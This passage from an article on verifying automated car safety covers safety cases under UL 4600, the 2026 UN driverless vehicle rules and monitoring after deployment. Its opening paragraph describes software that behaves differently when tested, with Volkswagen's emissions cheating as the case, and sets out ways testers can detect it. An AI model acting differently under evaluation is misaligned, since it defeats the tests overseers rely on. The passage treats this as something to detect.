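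Repeating the same tests won't reveal that a system behaves differently when tested, but changing the conditions can. Researchers at West Virginia University found Volkswagen's excess emissions by driving the cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment. For an automated car, testers can compare matched encounters in the simulator, on the track and in recordings from public roads. They can also train a separate program to guess from the driving software's internal values whether the input comes from a test. If it guesses no better than chance, the driving software is less likely to be using the difference between tests and ordinary driving, although a better program might still detect it.

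### Combining the evidence in a safety case

No single method supports every premise, so developers of safety-critical systems write a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use, with evidence for each step. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, requires one for automated vehicles. Koopman, the critic of aggregate crash figures, was its principal author. The developer has to state the claims, evidence and assumptions, and independent assessors look for gaps, but the standard doesn't set a number of miles or a pass mark.

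Part of a safety case for school buses might begin with the claim that the taxi stops for every bus with flashing red lights in its ODD. The developer could support it with four pieces of evidence:

- In 300 staged encounters the taxi stopped, and in matched runs with the lights off it drove past.
- The planner's code applies the same stopping rule to anything that the perception software flags as a stopped school bus.
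- A proof shows that a taxi travelling at 14 metres per second stops within 23.3 metres of the point at which the flag appears, if it starts braking within half a second and slows by 6 metres per second squared.
- Engineers repeated the staged encounters with the current software and cameras.

The remaining assumption is that the software flags every such bus early enough, for example when it is at least 30 metres away. An assessor can now ask whether the 300 encounters included low sun, hills and buses half hidden by a lorry. A single score summarising the same evidence would not give her anything so specific to question.

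The format doesn't specify how much evidence is enough. Someone still has to judge how much confidence the four pieces of evidence give together, and the pieces may be less independent than they look. If the staged encounters and the braking measurements came from the same simulator, one error in it would weaken both. Song and colleagues found that companies combine simulation, hardware tests, tracks and public roads because each produces a different kind of evidence, but that practitioners still lack a good way to decide whether the combined evidence is comprehensive and convincing. One practitioner pointed out that software simulation can't expose hardware failures or delays, however many scenarios it includes.

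On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a United Nations body, adopted the first global regulations for fully automated driving (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). The regulations follow a safety-case approach, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026), from the Emirates news agency WAM, gives the main requirements. Manufacturers must show that their system poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as well as a competent human. Their simulators and other test environments must meet credibility criteria, which helps establish that a pass in simulation counts as a pass. Manufacturers also need an audited safety management system for the product's whole life, which bears on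 whether the mechanism in use is still the one they tested.

The forum adopted identical rules under two agreements. Under the 1958 agreement, a car approved in one member country can be sold in the others without further checks. The United States, Canada and China don't belong to it, and they voted for the rules under a 1998 agreement that doesn't require countries to accept each other's approvals. Before the vote, the law firm Sidley explained in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) that countries in the 1998 agreement put such rules into effect through their own regulatory processes. American developers therefore have no new duty until American regulators act.

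Reports differ on when the rules will enter into force. *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, an AFP story in The Korea Herald, quotes a UN official who expected this in January 2027, while WAM reported that it would take roughly a month.

### Monitoring after deployment

The UN rules also require manufacturers to monitor their cars after launch and to equip them to store safety data. This monitoring covers the mechanism in use on public roads, including in situations that were never tested, so it can reveal failures of both the same-mechanism premise and the resemblance premise.

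Monitoring works best when developers track the assumptions in the safety case as well as crashes. UL 4600 calls such measures *safety performance indicators*. Suppose a developer assumes that the software flags 99.9% of stopped buses from at least 30 metres away. If the fleet meets 2,700 stopped buses, we would expect the software to flag about three of them too late. Twenty late flags would refute the assumption, possibly before anyone was hurt, whereas the crash rate might not change noticeably for years.

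A car's software can also compare the current speed, light and number of road users with the ranges that testers covered, and slow down or stop the car when a value falls outside them. This keeps the car closer to situations in which the resemblance premise is plausible, but only for quantities that the software measures. For example, the software would not flag a child's hand on the door handle of a parked car as unusual.

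Logs have a similar weakness, because a bus that the software never detected won't be among the buses it flagged late. Developers need an independent record, such as video that people review or footage from the cameras that some American school buses carry to catch drivers who illegally pass them. Monitoring also finds a failure only after it has happened on a public road, as with the faults behind Waymo's two recalls.
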